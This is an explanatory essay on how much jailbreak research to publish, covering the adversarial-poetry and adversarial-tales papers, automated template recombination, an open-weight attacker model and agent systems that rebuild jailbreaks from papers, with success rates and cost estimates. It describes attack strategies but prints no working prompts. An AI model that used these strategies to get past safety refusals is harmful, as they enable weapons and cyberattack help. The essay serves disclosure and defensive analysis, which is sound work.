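# The risk that remains when an attack idea is published and its details are withheld

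## What is published and what is held back when an attack is disclosed?

Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, build them to refuse some requests, such as requests for instructions for making weapons or code for breaking into computers. Researchers look for ways around these refusals, partly because developers can't fix weaknesses they don't know about. When researchers find one, they have to decide how much of it to make public. In several papers from 2025 and 2026, they made the same compromise. They published the attack idea, which is the general strategy, and withheld the artifacts, which are the exact prompts, templates, code, settings or data used to carry it out.

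Withholding the artifacts makes misuse harder but not impossible. A reader who knows the idea can still try adaptation, which means building a working attack from a published idea or changing a known attack to fit a new target. The risk that remains is called the residual risk. It is an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. People in software security and biology faced such hazards long before chatbots existed.

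### Safeguards, jailbreaks and how researchers count them

*Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the layers of safeguards that commercial models usually have. Filters screen what the user types, training makes the model tend to refuse harmful requests, and further checks examine the answer before the user sees it. In training, developers show the model many requests with good and bad replies and reward the good ones. A request that looks unlike those examples may not trigger a refusal.

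A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent. It doesn't have to involve hacking in the ordinary sense. In the studies below, the attacker only sends text to the model, as any customer can.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack gets the forbidden output under a stated rule. If researchers collect 500 answers and label 310 of them unsafe, the rate is 310/500, or 62%. The rate depends heavily on the rule. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) had three of the tested language models vote on each answer, including their own, and had people check a sample. An answer counted as unsafe if two of the three models voted that way. "Unsafe" covered step-by-step instructions, whether or not they would work, and also answers that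 merely went along with a harmful request. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) counted whole conversations of up to ten rounds, and declared a jailbreak only when the median score of three judges reached 4 on a 5-point scale, the point at which an answer becomes specific and mostly usable. Four of the 15 conversations met that rule, or 26.7%. Because the rules differ, comparing that figure with the 62% would not show which attack is better.

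Coordinated disclosure means telling the affected developers about a weakness privately first and publishing after a fix or an agreed date. The researcher usually gives them a proof of concept, a minimal working demonstration that someone can exploit the weakness. This arrangement suits a flaw in one product with one owner, but if a jailbreak works on the models of nine companies, they may not all finish their fixes by the agreed date.

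Delaying publication of an attack does not protect the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Anyone can download such a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the developer cannot recall or update those copies afterwards. By contrast, a company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter within days of a private warning.

### From a bare announcement to a ready-to-run attack

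Researchers can disclose an attack in many degrees of detail, and the disclosure level is how much detail they publish. The table lists the levels from least to most specific and shows how each applies to the poetry attack that Bisconti and colleagues published in November 2025.

| Disclosure level | What becomes public | The poetry attack in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Existence only | That somebody has got past a safeguard, perhaps with the name of the model | Public |
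| Class of weakness | The kind of failure, such as refusals that break down when the style of a request changes | Public |
| Mechanism | The strategy and, where anyone knows it, the reason it works | Strategy public, reason still unknown |
| Sanitised example | A harmless stand-in with the shape of the real attack | Public, one short verse |
| Template | A reusable form with a gap for the forbidden request | General outline only |
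| Code | A program, or an instruction to another model, that produces attacks automatically | General outline only |
| Full set of working inputs | The exact texts that succeeded | Withheld |

Once a paper describes how an attack works, the idea is public, even if the paper withholds the artifacts (templates, code and working inputs). A sanitised example falls between the two, because it does not work as an attack by itself but gives a careful reader more information than a description would.

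The table orders material by how specific it is, not by how dangerous it is. Exact prompts can stop working after a model update, which Wang and colleagues point out can completely change how a model responds to the same text. Code that writes prompts can write new ones after the update. So a paper that withholds a hundred working prompts but releases the program that made them leaves out the last level in the table, but may still have released the material that stays useful for longer.

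### The poems

The attack comes from Icaro Lab, part of the Italian AI safety group DEXAI, together with researchers at Sapienza University of Rome. The paper's title more or less states the idea, which is that many models will answer a forbidden request if someone rewrites it as a poem.

The team wrote 20 such poems by hand, in English and Italian. Eight were about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards, six about cyberattacks, three about manipulating people, and three about loss of control, such as an AI system copying itself elsewhere. They sent each poem once to each of 25 models from nine providers, with no follow-up messages. Of the 500 attempts, 62% succeeded. The number of poems that drew an unsafe answer ranged from none for OpenAI's GPT-5 nano to all 20 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

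Results from twenty poems by skilled writers might reflect only the writers' skill. To test the effect of verse itself, Bisconti and colleagues took 1,200 harmful requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons (which has release rules of its own), and had one of the tested models, DeepSeek-R1, turn each into verse in a single step. They ran the plain and poetic versions through all 25 models and collected roughly 60,000 answers. The plain requests succeeded 8.08% of the time and the poems 43.07%. The increase again varied widely by provider. The rate for DeepSeek's models rose from about 10% to 72%, while OpenAI's rose from 1.8% to 8.7% and Anthropic's from 2.1% to 5.2%. All these figures are for model versions from late 2025 under the providers' default settings.

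The paper prints none of the 20 poems. Instead, it prints a verse about a baker and his oven that ends by asking for a cake recipe. Press coverage spread the idea and the verse much more widely than the paper alone would have. The Decoder's *Roses are red, violets are blue, if you phrase it as poem* reprinted the verse and reported that the researchers had kept the real prompts private for safety reasons and that attackers could automate turning prompts into poems.

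Matteo Prandi, a co-author, discussed the decision in an interview with The Verge. Landymore reports in *AI Researchers Say They've Invented Incantations Too Dangerous to Release*, an article for the news site Futurism, that Prandi called the poems too dangerous to publish and also said they were something "that almost everybody can do".

These two remarks are in tension, though both can be partly right. If almost everybody can write such a poem, withholding 20 of them does little to stop someone willing to spend an evening on it. But a finished poem saves that evening, and many people who would paste a text will not compose one. The claim that almost everybody can write one is also just one author's impression, reported second-hand. The study did not give outsiders the idea and have them try to write their own poems, which is the test that would settle how much the withholding achieved.

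The 43% success rate doesn't show how well an outsider who has read only the paper would do, because it was achieved with both the published idea and some of the withheld material. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the verse, but its instructions included five of the team's withheld poems as examples of style, which it was told not to borrow content from. An outsider might do worse than 43% without good examples. They might also do better, because the study forbade second attempts and a real attacker will try again after a refusal. Bisconti and colleagues also warn that other ways of generating the verse may give different numbers.

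Withholding has a price for honest readers as well, who cannot check the 62% without the poems.

### What the same lab published next

In January 2026 the lab extended the attack from poems to stories. In *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026) hid harmful requests in 40 short pieces of fiction, tried them on 26 models, and reported a success rate of 71.3%. This is higher than the earlier 62%, but the two figures are only loosely comparable. Some of the paper's tables give 71.3% for the ten best-performing prompts, while another gives almost the same average for all 40 stories, so it is unclear which set the reported rate covers. The printed definition of an unsafe answer also drops one item from the November version, mere compliance.

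The January paper states explicitly that the lab will publish neither the prompts nor the models' answers. Instead, the lab offers controlled access, which means giving withheld artifacts only to vetted people under stated conditions. Researchers with a legitimate interest may apply, and the lab decides case by case. According to the paper, the published description is "sufficient for qualified professionals to reproduce the methodological setup" while limiting the wider spread of the technique.

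If this is accurate, withholding details filters readers by skill rather than intention. If a competent, honest researcher can rebuild the set-up from the description, so can a competent, dishonest one, and the precaution keeps out only the unskilled and the lazy. They may be most of the people worth keeping out, but this is narrower protection than the phrase "too dangerous to release" suggests. The paper also belongs further up the table than its own statement implies. According to the statement, the paper describes the template only at a high level, but its body includes a skeleton of an attack story with the harmful content cut out and the place marked.

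In May 2026, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues published a third paper, *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, on why the poems work. Eight of its nine authors had also signed the November paper. They studied one open-weight model, Qwen3-14B, on which converted poems succeeded 46.92% of the time, against 10.44% for the plain requests. They removed poetic devices from successful poems and added them to plain requests that the model had refused, to see whether the outcome changed. No single device was necessary or sufficient. The model's internal attention patterns distinguished verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy, but predicted whether the answer would be safe with only about 66% accuracy. So the model detects the poetic form but still answers. The paper discloses the mechanism behind the attack, which the November paper had not explained.

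The same paper also publishes material of a kind that the group withheld in November. An appendix contains the text of an instruction for converting plain requests into verse, along with the opening lines of four example poems. The November paper only summarised its instruction and mentioned five examples, which came from the withheld set. The printed instruction may not be identical to the earlier one, and the appendix does not say where its four examples come from. In the table's order, this material belongs with code because its purpose is to produce attacks in quantity.

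Sorokoletova and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may make such attacks easier. As a precaution, they release no "direct reusable attack dataset", and they say they show sensitive examples and details only as far as the scientific analysis requires. They do withhold the dataset, but they print an instruction for making one, which is harder to reconcile with that precaution. Other groups need the instruction's wording to repeat the conversion, and Sorokoletova and colleagues may have thought the risk acceptable six months on. An attack is as fully disclosed as the most detailed publication about it, so withholding details protects only until a later paper, interview or appendix reveals them.

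### Where other papers of 2026 stop

Other researchers make different choices about what to withhold, and these are sometimes hard to explain by risk alone. Owiredu-Ashley, who works independently, built a system in which one language model attacks another over several rounds. He withholds the attack prompts and the descriptions of two of his five test objectives, but will share them with researchers on request. He names the approaches that succeeded only by broad type, such as presenting a request as academic work, and notes that earlier literature had already documented them. He argues that he therefore found no new technical flaw and had nothing specific to report, so he notified none of the three companies whose models he tested.

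By the paper's account, everything except a handful of prompts is public, including the scoring code, the conversation logs and the attacking model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 that he trained for the purpose. He had to train it because ordinary models make poor attackers. In early trials, GPT-4 refused about 85% of his requests to write attack prompts. The released model removes that obstacle for others as well. It is erratic, however. In long conversations it drifted from its objective and began thanking its target for the thoughtful insights, and 15 conversations are too few to show how well it attacks. An update could make the withheld prompts useless, but the released model can be used to write new ones.

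Wang and colleagues broke existing attacks down into short components and had a language model recombine these into templates. Each template has a placeholder for the harmful request, which the researchers fill from AdvBench, a standard list of such requests. Against a model with several layers of defence, their method succeeded 59.61% of the time, compared with 41.92% for the best of four older methods. On most of the models tested, it needed little more than one query per success. The abstract links to a public artifact.

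A template with an empty placeholder is almost as useful to an attacker as one with a harmful request filled in, because attackers supply their own requests. It could still be called sanitised, because it contains nothing harmful to read. If the public artifact contains the working templates, leaving out the requests spares readers unpleasant text but does little to protect the models. The baker's verse in the poetry paper also lacks a harmful request, but it is a single illustration that nobody has tuned or tested for use with other subjects. Neither paper publishes harmful requests, but their disclosure levels are quite different.

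### Residual risk and the risk that was there before

A weakness is dangerous before anyone writes about it. The 25 models in the poetry study would have answered those poems in October 2025 just as they did in November, and anyone might have found the technique by chance. Even the plain requests succeeded 8% of the time. The residual risk is all the risk that remains after the authors publish the idea and withhold the artifacts, so it includes some risk that they did not create.

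Suppose, for illustration, that 10 people a year would exploit a weakness if no paper appeared, 14 if a paper described the idea, and 40 if it also printed the working prompts. If the paper describes the idea but withholds the prompts, the residual risk is 14 people a year. Publishing the idea added 4 of these, and withholding the prompts prevented another 26. Blaming the paper for all 14 overstates its harm, and an author who mentions only the 26 leaves out the 4 that the paper added.

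Much of what the papers say in their own defence concerns one of these differences. Owiredu-Ashley says that his successful approaches were already in the literature, which implies that publication added next to nothing. For approaches that familiar, he is probably right about the paper's text, though the attacking model is a separate matter. The poetry paper can't use that argument as much. It cites earlier work on disguising requests through style, but it also presents verse as a relatively unexplored form of attack, and the newer an idea is, the more its publication adds. Its case for withholding rests on the other difference, between the idea alone and the idea with the poems. Prandi's "almost everybody" suggests that this difference is small.

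None of these papers measures either quantity. Harm depends not only on an attack's success rate but also on how many people try it, whether the answers they get are correct, and what they do with them. The risk can also change after publication. If a developer reads the paper and repairs its model, the residual risk from that model can fall below its level before publication, which is the best reason for publishing. Copies of an open-weight model that people downloaded before the repair don't receive it, so any risk that publication added to those copies remains.

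## Why does an idea carry risk without its working examples?

The poetry paper omits all 20 poems, but it still helps an attacker by showing that many models' refusals can fail and that verse is one way to make them fail. The press coverage also helps an attacker by reporting that a co-author thought the poems too dangerous to publish.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) classifies dangers of this kind, though Bostrom did not try to measure how common or serious the harms are. The paper defines a data hazard as a risk from spreading specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a bomb. An idea hazard comes from spreading a general idea, "even without a data-rich detailed specification". By these definitions, the withheld poems are data, and the advice to rewrite a request as verse is an idea.

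Nick Bostrom's "Information Hazards" gives the idea of using nuclear fission in a bomb as an example of an idea hazard. Bostrom writes that this idea may be enough guidance for "a suitably prepared developer", who can work out the details. Much of the disagreement about withholding details is over how many people are suitably prepared.

### What the idea alone gives away

The simplest thing a reader learns from a published idea is that the goal is achievable. A chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, written with Graham Spinardi, traces this effect through the history of the atomic bomb. During the Second World War, the German and Soviet governments doubted that a bomb was feasible enough to justify the cost. The American explosions of 1945 removed that doubt. The explosions and the threat that Soviet leaders saw in the West explain why the Soviet Union moved that year from modest research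 to an all-out effort.

MacKenzie compares this to learning to ride a bicycle. Watching an older sister ride can keep a child from deciding after a few falls that riding is impossible, even though it doesn't teach the child to balance. Similarly, someone who gets refusals for their first five poems, but knows that the researchers' verse succeeded in 62% of attempts, has reason to blame their own wording and try a sixth.

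A published idea also narrows an adversary's search. In 1945 the US government released a history of its atomic bomb project, which disclosed that the project had produced two usable bomb materials. The fact that two different designs had worked was hardly secret either. Later programmes could concentrate on one material and one design, and save what they would have spent on the others. Bostrom argues that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary "faces a vast search task", and anyone who points out the most potent ways shortens that task.

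Drawing attention to a potent idea can add risk even when the idea is already public, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Owiredu-Ashley says in his defence that his successful approaches were already in the literature, but reporting them still adds a little risk. Some published jailbreaks no longer work, so a paper that reports which ones still succeed against current models saves a reader from testing them all.

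Attempts at secrecy can also draw attention, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the secret is valuable. In 1979 the US Department of Energy went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a radical magazine, from printing an article of conjectures about the hydrogen bomb. According to MacKenzie, the case drew attention to the article, in effect confirmed some of its guesses, and made collecting such information a libertarian cause. A student working for the American Civil Liberties Union then found a detailed technical report, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. News stories about poems too dangerous to publish are a much milder example of the same effect.

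Attention can also mislead attackers. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, also had biological weapons, which failed repeatedly. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that the cult's leader concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Bleek doubts that the US government intended this.

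Bostrom uses "template hazard" for the risk that people or organisations learn by imitating an example, often without noticing what they are copying, as when someone picks up a bad role model's habits. Despite the shared word, a jailbreak template is closer to what he calls data. The baker's verse in the poetry paper is a better fit for template hazard, because a reader can imitate its form.

### The cost of finding an idea and the cost of building it

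Bostrom's remark about search suggests a rough calculation. An attacker has to find an idea that works and then build the attack. If a share *p* of candidate ideas works and testing one takes *t* hours, finding a working idea takes *t*/*p* hours on average. If building then takes *b* hours, the average total is

*t*/*p* + *b*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 idea in 100 works, testing each idea takes 2 hours, and building an attack from a working idea takes 20. Finding a working idea then takes 2/0.01 = 200 hours on average, and the whole attack takes 220. Once someone publishes the idea, an attacker can skip the 200 hours of searching and spend only the 20 hours on building. Publishing the working prompts too would cut the remaining time to almost nothing, so withholding them preserves about 20 of the original 220 hours of work.

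The result is very different if building takes 2,000 hours.

| Time to build | Total cost with nothing published | Cost with the idea published | Share of the total that withholding protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 220 hours | 20 hours | 9% |
| 2,000 hours | 2,200 hours | 2,000 hours | 91% |

In both rows the authors publish the strategy and withhold the prompts, but they give away nearly everything in the top row and very little in the bottom row. The difference depends on how the effort of building compares with the effort of searching, not on how alarming the withheld prompts look.

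Averages don't show how publication affects casual attackers, who give up. Suppose someone will spend 40 hours on an attack that takes 20 hours to build. Before publication, they have time to test ten ideas, and the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 10%. After publication, in this simple model, they are certain to finish, with 20 hours to spare. If building takes 2,000 hours, they don't finish in either case. So when an attack is quick to build, publishing the idea may matter most for people who would never have completed the search.

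The model is crude in three ways. It assumes that attackers try ideas at random, whereas an experienced attacker knows which kinds to try first and so gains less from publication. It leaves out developers, who may fix the weakness while attackers are still building. It also treats finding an idea and building the attack as separate steps, although they overlap in jailbreaking. To test whether verse gets past a refusal, an attacker has to write a poem and send it, and if the test succeeds, the attacker already has one working input. The attacker still has to make the attack reliable and adapt it to other requests and models, and only measurement can show how long that takes.

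### One success among many attackers

Even if each reader is unlikely to rebuild an attack without the withheld prompts, the chance that at least one of them will can be high. If each of 100 attackers has a 2% chance of rebuilding the attack, and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87%.

If one person gets the attack to work, they can post the result, and others can then use it without any skill. That person might prefer to keep it private, since a public jailbreak may prompt a fix and a private one may keep working. The researchers who withheld the prompts cannot control that choice.

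Partial protection looks weak when there are many attackers. If 100 attackers try independently, and withholding the details halves each one's chance of success from 2% to 1%, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 63%. Withholding would have to cut each attacker's chance to about 0.1%, a twentieth of the original 2%, to bring that below 10%.

Real attempts are rarely independent, however. The attackers have all read the same paper, and if it omits something essential, they may all get stuck at the same point. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the paper has such a gap and nobody succeeds, and a 50% chance that it has no gap and each attacker has a 4% chance of success. Each attacker's average chance is still 2%, but the chance of at least one success falls from 87% to about 49%. If all the attackers were bound to succeed or fail together, it would be only 2%. A model update that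 breaks the attack for everyone also makes their outcomes correlated.

Other departures from independence raise the figure. Attackers who compare notes can combine partial results that none of them could have finished alone. Skill can also vary, so an average success rate of 2% could describe 98 people with no chance and two experts who are nearly certain to succeed. In that case, withholding the prompts would stop the other 98 only until one of the experts shared the result.

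### Skills that no document contains

Studies of weapons programmes give serious reason to think that ideas alone are less dangerous than they may seem. Building a weapon can take far longer than outsiders expect, because documents leave out much of the skill required.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) distinguish tacit knowledge from explicit knowledge, which people can write down and send to a stranger. Tacit knowledge resides in people rather than in words, equations or diagrams, and they usually pass it on in person. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that bomb design depends heavily on tacit knowledge, so if all the designers stopped work and trained no successors, later generations would partly have to reinvent the bomb, even if they had the documents.

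Building the first atomic bomb took a great deal of work after physicists had the idea. When the Los Alamos laboratory opened in 1943, the idea was essentially in place. A year earlier, Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, had guessed that three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Within three years the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

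Copying an atomic bomb was also slow. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of an American bomb. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Soviet designers set out simply to copy it. Despite having excellent physicists and Stalin's full backing, they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. US officials have said that China later gave Pakistan a proven design, which Pakistan needed several years to master. MacKenzie quotes one official as saying that a "cookbook design doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try".

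These histories don't isolate the effect of missing skill. The Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by the war, so nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. American weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that computer programs did not remove the need for human judgment. They may have said this to argue against a ban on nuclear tests, though the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. MacKenzie also accepts that a group taking short cuts might manage a crude device with much less skill.

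Biological weapons provide similar evidence. Aum Shinrikyo had millions of dollars, and the head of its biological programme had studied virology at doctoral level, yet its biological attacks apparently harmed no one. Bleek thinks the cult lacked the tacit knowledge needed to work with bacteria. He also describes much bungling, and warns against generalising from one very strange case.

The cult's nerve gas did kill people. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) interviewed former leaders of the cult for *Aum Shinrikyo*. When Danzig presented the findings, he said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas with chemical weapons a person with the right training can "follow the recipe" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The same attackers, with the same money, therefore faced a higher barrier with biological weapons than with chemical ones.

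In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) studied larger programmes, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union. Having the information and the experts did not guarantee success there either. Success also depended heavily on how managers organised the work, and covert programmes had extra trouble because secrecy restricts what colleagues can learn from one another.

All of these are histories of a few programmes. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) instead reports an experiment in which 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols, which resembles having an idea without its artifacts, except that they could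 search for protocols online. A random half could use the internet but no language models. The others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with language models completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The models did seem to help people get started. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored, a larger share of people with models than without reached the step. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, which fits the view that people learn such skills better by watching than by reading.

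So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers estimate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence. Hong and colleagues also caution against using results from mid-2025 models as a worst case. A completion rate of about 6% is not reassuring either if many people try, as the many-attackers calculation shows. But the trial supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks. Few would-be attackers will reach that starting point, and each attempt takes weeks.

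Tacit knowledge is a good reason to worry less about published ideas, but a weaker reason to withhold details. Suppose that 1,500 of the 2,000 hours of building are spent on skills that can't be learned from a document. An attacker would need those hours even if every detail were published, so withholding the details protects only the other 500 of the 2,200 total hours, or 23%, rather than the 91% in the table. The Soviet and Pakistani cases fit this, since both countries reportedly had detailed designs and still needed years.

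### Why a chatbot is easier to practise on

Attacks on chatbots face few of these obstacles. A jailbreak like those in the poetry study is only text, so it needs no laboratory or materials and anyone can copy it exactly. The chatbot answers within seconds or minutes, and a failed attempt wastes only the time spent writing it, whereas a ruined cell culture can set the work back by days. An attacker can therefore learn by trial and error much faster than the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial could.

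Attackers can also use a machine to supply some of the skill. MacKenzie notes that the boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge moves as people systematise skills and build them into machines, and jailbreaks are a clear example. A language model wrote most of the verse in the poetry study, so an attacker with a good instruction for such a model doesn't need to know how to write a poem. Attackers still need some skill, such as sensing from a refusal which part of a request caused it. The model may also refuse to help, as GPT-4 did with most of Owiredu-Ashley's requests to write attacks in his early trials. But these are probably much smaller hurdles than keeping cells alive.

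An attacker can still face practical barriers after a jailbreak succeeds. If the forbidden output is a laboratory procedure, the attacker has to carry it out and meets the same difficulties as the participants in the trial. Those participants already had part of what a jailbreak would provide, because they used models with the safety classifiers (filters for dangerous content) switched off. If the output is a fraudulent email or malicious code, the attacker may have little left to do. The withheld poems include requests of both kinds. Withholding them all treats the two kinds the same, although a successful cyberattack prompt probably leaves the attacker much closer to doing harm than a successful request for a laboratory procedure.

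### Kerckhoffs's principle

Critics of secrecy in security often cite a rule from cryptography. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how the system works, as long as the key stays secret. The key is a short piece of secret information, such as a password or a number, that sets up the cipher for its users. His reasons were practical, since many people have to know how a system works, enemies capture equipment, and changing a key is much easier than replacing the system.

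Chatbot developers should assume that attackers know every published strategy, including verse and fiction. A safeguard that works only if no attacker thinks of using poetry is weak, whether or not anyone writes a paper about the method.

Kerckhoffs was advising people who were choosing a system. He was not considering what to announce about a system that already fails his test while millions of people use it, so his advice does not imply that researchers should publish every weakness immediately, with or without the prompts.

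He still thought some secrecy useful, since his own scheme relies on a secret key. Withheld prompts are a poor substitute for such a key. A good key has so many possible values that an attacker who knows everything else about the system still can't guess it, and its owners can change it if it leaks. But an attacker doesn't need a particular withheld poem, only another that works as well, and the number of poems that work is unknown. If the withheld poem leaks, the researchers can't replace it with a new secret, so the developer has to repair the model.

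## How is a general description turned into a working attack, and how much do missing details slow this?

The protection gained by withholding an attack's details depends largely on how long it takes to build the attack from its description. Researchers have begun to measure this by giving public descriptions to agents, meaning language models that can write and run programs, read the results and try again. Some experiments rebuild jailbreaks, while others build software exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software.

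### Four routes from a description to an attack

The most direct way to turn a general description into a working attack is to write new examples of it. Someone who has read that requests written in verse get past refusals can write one, or ask a language model for a hundred. This is easiest when the description covers a huge class of texts, because the attacker needs only one that works.

An attacker can also move an attack to another target. The same text sometimes works on another company's model, but sometimes it has to be reworded because the new target has different filters or training. A reader of the paper can't know in advance whether the text will work unchanged on a model the researchers didn't test, but a few queries will usually give a first indication.

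An idea that fails alone may work when combined with known methods. For example, if a new method gets past a model's trained refusals but a filter still catches the request, an older method may get it past the filter. Wang and colleagues combined methods systematically by breaking existing attacks into components and having a model recombine them.

The remaining route is to automate the trial and error. A program proposes a text, sends it to the target, has another model judge the reply, and revises the text or tries a new one. The attacking model that Owiredu-Ashley released was trained for this kind of work. Automation can also speed up the other three routes, and most attacks in recent papers use more than one route.

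### A new jailbreak made of old parts

In the summer of 2025, a researcher was building monitors to catch AI agents that misbehave in secret. To get realistic examples, the researcher wrote a prompt that made language models invent transcripts of misbehaving agents. In September, the researcher began to wonder whether somebody could misuse this prompt, and in two to three hours turned it into a template that reliably jailbroke one model and had a gap for any harmful request. After roughly three days of checking, the researcher found that the template worked on three of four leading models without model-specific adjustments.

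A literature search then showed that others had already published every technique in the template, some in 2023, and that only the combination was new. In a later test with 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks, the template succeeded 84% to 100% of the time on the nine most vulnerable of 23 models. It never succeeded on the three newest Anthropic models in the test. The researcher has published the general kinds of technique involved but not the template or how its parts fit together.

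The two to three hours are weak evidence of how long a stranger would need, because this researcher had already built the tool that became the jailbreak. They are better evidence that an artifact made for safety research can quickly be turned into an attack. A stranger who has only the list of techniques still has to find a combination that works, with little help from the list. Even the researcher was wrong about which parts the attack needed, and removing six components one at a time showed that one contributed nothing. The parts that mattered also differed between models. Removing another component cut success on Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 98 percentage points but left Gemini 2.5 Pro at 47%.

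An attacker can do without that understanding if trying combinations is cheap. FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, combined simple known techniques to build new universal jailbreaks, which work for many different harmful requests. Its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably, and the estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could both be jailbroken for much less. So the same public techniques can be nearly enough to jailbreak one model but far from enough for another released at about the same time.

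A paper can therefore add risk even if every technique in it was already known, because it can reveal that some combination of them works against current models.

### Rebuilding jailbreaks from their papers

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of turning published papers into working attacks. It describes a system in which agents read a jailbreak paper and write a program that carries out the attack. The system is meant to keep safety benchmarks up to date with new attacks, which engineers otherwise add by hand, often weeks or months after publication.

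Three agents do the work, each running on a different company's model. A planner reads the paper and writes a specification, copying any prompt templates word for word. A coder turns the specification into a program, using any code released with the paper as a guide. An auditor compares the program with the specification line by line and sends back a list of errors for the coder to fix. The system then runs the attack under conditions as close as possible to those in the paper and compares the success rates. If the copy's rate is more than 10 points below the paper's, another agent looks for the cause and attempts one repair.

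Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 attacks from 26 papers this way. Writing a program took 28.2 minutes on average, and 82% of the runs finished within an hour. The average success rate was 0.26 points higher than the original papers reported. This makes the copies look slightly closer to the originals than they were, because those that beat the original offset those that fell short. Individual results ranged from 16 points below the original to 20 points above, and the typical gap in either direction was 5.7 points.

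The half hour also excludes the time spent writing a shared library of about 2,000 lines of code, which the agents use for routine work such as sending queries and recording answers. On average, the library supplies 82.5% of the code that a finished attack uses. Fang and colleagues have released their code, so others don't need to write the library themselves.

The agents had usable code from the original authors for 22 of the attacks and only the paper for the other eight. The eight copies made without code succeeded 85.6% of the time on average, compared with 90.0% in the original papers, while the 22 made with code averaged about 2 percentage points above their originals. These averages are calculated from the study's table of results. The difference suggests that missing code lowers the success rate by a few points, though the two groups contain different attacks and their results might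 have differed anyway.

A separate test removes that doubt because agents rebuilt the same five attacks twice, once from the text alone and once from the text and the code. The attacks succeeded 66.5% of the time on average when built from the text alone, and 86.3% when the agents also had the code. The original papers had reported 77.0%, so the versions built with code outperformed the originals, partly because they retried more reliably.

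The benefit of having the code ranged from about 5 points for two of the attacks to 49 for another. The attacks that gained little depended mostly on wording. Those that gained most needed elaborate supporting programs, with default settings and retry rules that the papers did not give. For three of the five attacks, the text alone was enough to roughly match or beat the original result. For the most complicated attack, which runs over several rounds of conversation, the text alone gave about 51%, compared with the 100% reported in the original paper.

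Fang and colleagues chose some of the five because their copies had improved most on the original papers. This choice probably exaggerates the usual value of code. An attack that works half the time is still serious, because an attacker can try again. In these cases, withholding the code made the copies less reliable but did not prevent them.

This is evidence about withheld code, but only very weak evidence about withheld prompts. Jailbreak papers often print their templates, and the planner copies those word for word. A printed template gives an agent most of what a simple attack needs, so it isn't surprising that the agent can write the remaining program in half an hour. The agents would have had no such template for the poetry attack, so it would be a mistake to apply the 28 minutes or the 86% to it.

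The published success rate also helped, because the system could use it to identify defective copies worth repairing. Six of the 30 copies initially fell far enough short to trigger the repair step, and five of them improved. The average shortfall in this group shrank from 16.2 points to 7.6. An attacker who knows that an attack should work 90% of the time can do the same, whereas someone with only a vague description may not know whether a failure lies in the idea or in their own attempt. Authors rarely think of the success rate as sensitive, and honest readers need it, but publishing it makes an attack easier to rebuild.

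### The same attack on ten different models

After rebuilding the attacks, Fang and colleagues ran all 30 against ten models, using the same requests and the same judge. They kept the settings from each attack's original paper, so this tests how well the attacks work on new targets without being adapted to them.

Twenty of the 30 transferred easily between models, succeeding at least half the time on six or more of the ten. But success rates varied widely from model to model, as the averages for five of them show.

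| Target model | Average success of the 30 attacks | Notable results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.8% | No attack below 50% |
| GPT-4o | 74.5% | High across most kinds of attack |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.4% | One attack at 100% that never works on GPT-OSS-120B |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | Six attacks at 0%, one at 94% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1% | Fifteen attacks at 0%, one at 82% |

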